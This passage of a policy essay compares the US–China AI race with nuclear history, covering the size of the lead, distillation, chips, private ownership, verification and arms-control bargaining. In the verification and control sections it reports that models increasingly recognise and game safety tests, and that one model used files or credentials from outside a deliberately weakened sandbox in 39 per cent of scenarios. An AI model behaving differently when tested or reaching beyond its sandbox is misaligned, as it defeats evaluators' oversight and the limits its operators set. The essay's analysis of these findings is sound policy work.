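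The true lead may be larger than measured, because outside testers mostly see released models and American companies keep some of their strongest ones private. It may also be growing, because a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

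A seven-month lead would also matter more if progress were faster. If AI made research four times as fast, seven months would bring as much progress as 28 months do now. The trailing state's own AI would speed up its research too, though perhaps by less.

### What rivals can see and what a holder can show

American aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test within days. Training an AI model leaves no such airborne evidence, but companies sell access to their models. A rival can therefore learn a lot about a model by becoming a customer, an option the Soviet Union did not have with American bombs. A rival learns little this way about the models that companies hold back, or about how governments use models in secret.

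AI also lacks a clear threshold like that of a bomb, which either explodes or doesn't. In the simulated network attack, ability rises gradually, and none of the 32 steps marks the arrival of a decisive weapon. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026, reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3 averaged step 17 a month later.

The United States acquired the bomb suddenly but took years to build a large arsenal, so the contrast with AI is smaller than it looks. A state that is first to a new AI capability will probably also need time before it can do much with it. Gradual progress makes preventive war less tempting, as in the sea-lane example. But it also means that nervous governments may disagree about how much danger they are in, and one of them could attack over a minor advance.

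A state that trails in nuclear weapons can stop building them once enough would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Klyman and Piliero (2024) say in *AI and the A-bomb* that the advantages of AI, unlike those of nuclear weapons, don't plateau. If they are right, a trailing state could never have enough AI to feel safe and would have to rely on its nuclear weapons for security.

Ordinary AI skills such as programming are easy to demonstrate. Tests of how a model would behave in a dangerous situation are harder to interpret, because many models now recognise them as tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models in a few months. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2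 considered whether it might be in a test in 96 per cent of cases. A government could therefore see a model perform perfectly in exercises and still not know what it would do in a war. Secret access to a rival's network remains the hardest capability to demonstrate.

### Private owners

The US government owned the Manhattan Project and every bomb it produced, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. Counting military spending would narrow the gap somewhat, but companies are still the main source of progress.

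The companies cannot always decide how the government uses their models. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran at the time. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Truman did not have to worry that a supplier might object to how he used the bomb or alter it after delivery.

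This complicates any promise of restraint. A president who promised not to develop some capability would have to make several competing companies comply, and a company that published strict rules for its models could not promise that its government would follow them. China has a similar problem. Its policy of military-civil fusion speeds the flow of technologies like AI to the armed forces, but its developers also have investors to satisfy. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth $65 billion by July (CAISI, 2026). Foreign governments may not pay much attention to the distinction between a company and its government. Chinese analysts, for example, treated AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

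### Copying, open release and chips

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors before they could test their own. Someone who steals an AI model's weights can use the model almost immediately, given enough chips.

Developers can also copy part of a model's ability without stealing the model, by training another model on the better one's answers. This is called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba.

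Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American safeguards against distillation have since improved, and a person familiar with Z.ai told The Business Times that they were partly responsible for delaying the company's next flagship model. But Z.ai released a different model in November that it says matches much larger ones, so it can still make some progress when distillation is harder.

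The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says the model's weakness at hacking supports the claim that Moonshot used distillation. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against writing attacks, so a model trained on their outputs would have few examples to learn from. If this explains the weakness, a leading state could keep its most dangerous capabilities to itself for longer than its ordinary ones, even while its companies kept selling the rest.

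AI spreads furthest when companies publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The superpowers could agree to keep nuclear weapons from other countries because few others could build them. A similar agreement on AI would have to cover every company able to publish a strong model, and it would come too late for models already published.

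Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. In a study covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Toby Ord argues that equally tight security around AI would leave rivals close behind. The nuclear lesson that secrecy only delays rivals therefore applies to AI, but the delay would be months rather than years.

Chips are the closest AI equivalent of uranium. According to Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in large AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. That lead is much wider than the American lead in models and should take longer to close. Controlling physical inputs is probably the nuclear method that applies best to AI, but American officials could rely on it too much, as the CIA did when it expected a shortage of uranium ore to delay the Soviet bomb. Chips are also harder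 to detect than radioactive material, and running a published model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

### Many uses and incomplete control

Nuclear power stations don't need bomb-grade uranium, so an inspector who finds a country making it learns something about that country's intentions. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no such dividing line. The same system might help chemists find new medicines and a terrorist make a nerve agent. They recommend limiting what states do with AI instead of trying to contain the technology. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted rules for how their ships operated near each other without limiting the ships themselves. A similar agreement could require states to announce large training runs or report dangerous accidents. It would be easier to reach than a ban, but a state planning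 a surprise attack would have little reason to obey it.

Unlike a stored bomb, an AI agent takes many steps without a human order for each. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of harmful spontaneous behaviour in 2025, although skills that would make it possible were increasing, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. In later tests, reported by Help Net Security in November 2026, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment they were supposed to stay in. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for its successor.

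Even the lower figure would be alarming in a system with access to a rival's military networks. If an agent went further into such a network than its operators intended, the rival would have no reason to believe that the intrusion was an accident. Both nuclear superpowers had a similar worry about unauthorised launches. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared coded-lock technology for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, and they want an equivalent for AI. According to Hatz's summary of his work on such transfers, Jeffrey Ding argues that sharing a complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. AI safety methods are likely to be complex in this way.

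### The argument over the analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them by topic, from the early years of the bomb to the safety rules for power stations. She found broad agreement that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is too general, although there could be one in military AI.

Critics such as Klyman and Piliero think the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more than the similarities. Hatz replies that much of the literature comparing the two doesn't depend on close similarity. It draws on concepts such as deterrence, uses old failures as warnings, and shows that governments once seriously discussed proposals as radical as international ownership of atomic energy.

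Her reply works well for concepts and radical proposals but is less convincing for warnings. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if today's trailing states would object to a similar plan for similar reasons, so the warning also depends on a similarity. But that similarity has to be between the governments' situations, and whether AI resembles a bomb matters much less.

### Electricity, computing and code-breaking

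Some of the better comparisons for AI are civilian technologies such as electricity and computers. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw large productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 that factories had first put electric motors where their steam engines had been, and had to be redesigned before they gained much. Computers also took decades to show up clearly in productivity figures. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the countries that gained most from such technologies were those that spread them widely, which were not always the countries that invented them.

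On this view, a seven-month lead in models matters less than how quickly armies and industries learn to use them, so a state with slightly worse models could still come out ahead. The comparison may understate how quickly AI spreads, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within months, although using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a navy.

Code-breaking is a better precedent for secret access. During the Second World War, Britain read many German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine. The Allies often sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy before attacking, so that the Germans would think the plane had found it. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the British could not read those messages for about ten months. Britain's advantage was valuable in war, but it was useless as a threat and could be lost without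 warning. An AI system that found a way into a rival's command network would give its owner a similar advantage. The precedent does not fit AI in general, because everyone knows roughly which companies are ahead.

### Bargaining under fear and uncertainty

Lessons about the weapon itself transfer poorly to software because they mostly depend on physical facts, such as the fallout from a test or the years needed to build a reactor. Several lessons about bargaining should transfer better because they depend on what governments fear and what they don't know about each other.

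Stalin's fear that concessions would invite more pressure didn't depend on the technology involved, so a government that fell behind in AI might reason the same way. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also covers, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to see AI proposals that lock in one country's lead as similarly unfair. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of their common interests.

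The commitment problem applies most directly to AI, since a state's growing advantage makes its promises harder to believe, whatever the technology. States also seem likely to misjudge their rivals' progress again. American intelligence overestimated how long the US nuclear monopoly would last, and observers in 2026 disagreed about whether the United States led in AI by eight months or not at all.

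All these lessons rest heavily on one case, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge in their study of the Baruch Plan. Bargaining over AI also differs greatly from that case because China and Russia already have nuclear weapons, while Stalin had only a conventional army to answer the American monopoly. Unless AI can disarm them, they have less to fear from an American lead than Stalin did and less reason to go to war over it.

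States would also have less time to negotiate over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. More than six months passed between Baruch's speech to the United Nations and the commission's vote on his proposals, which is about as long as the American lead in AI. If a leading state tried to trade a new capability for an agreement, its rival might acquire the same capability before the talks ended.
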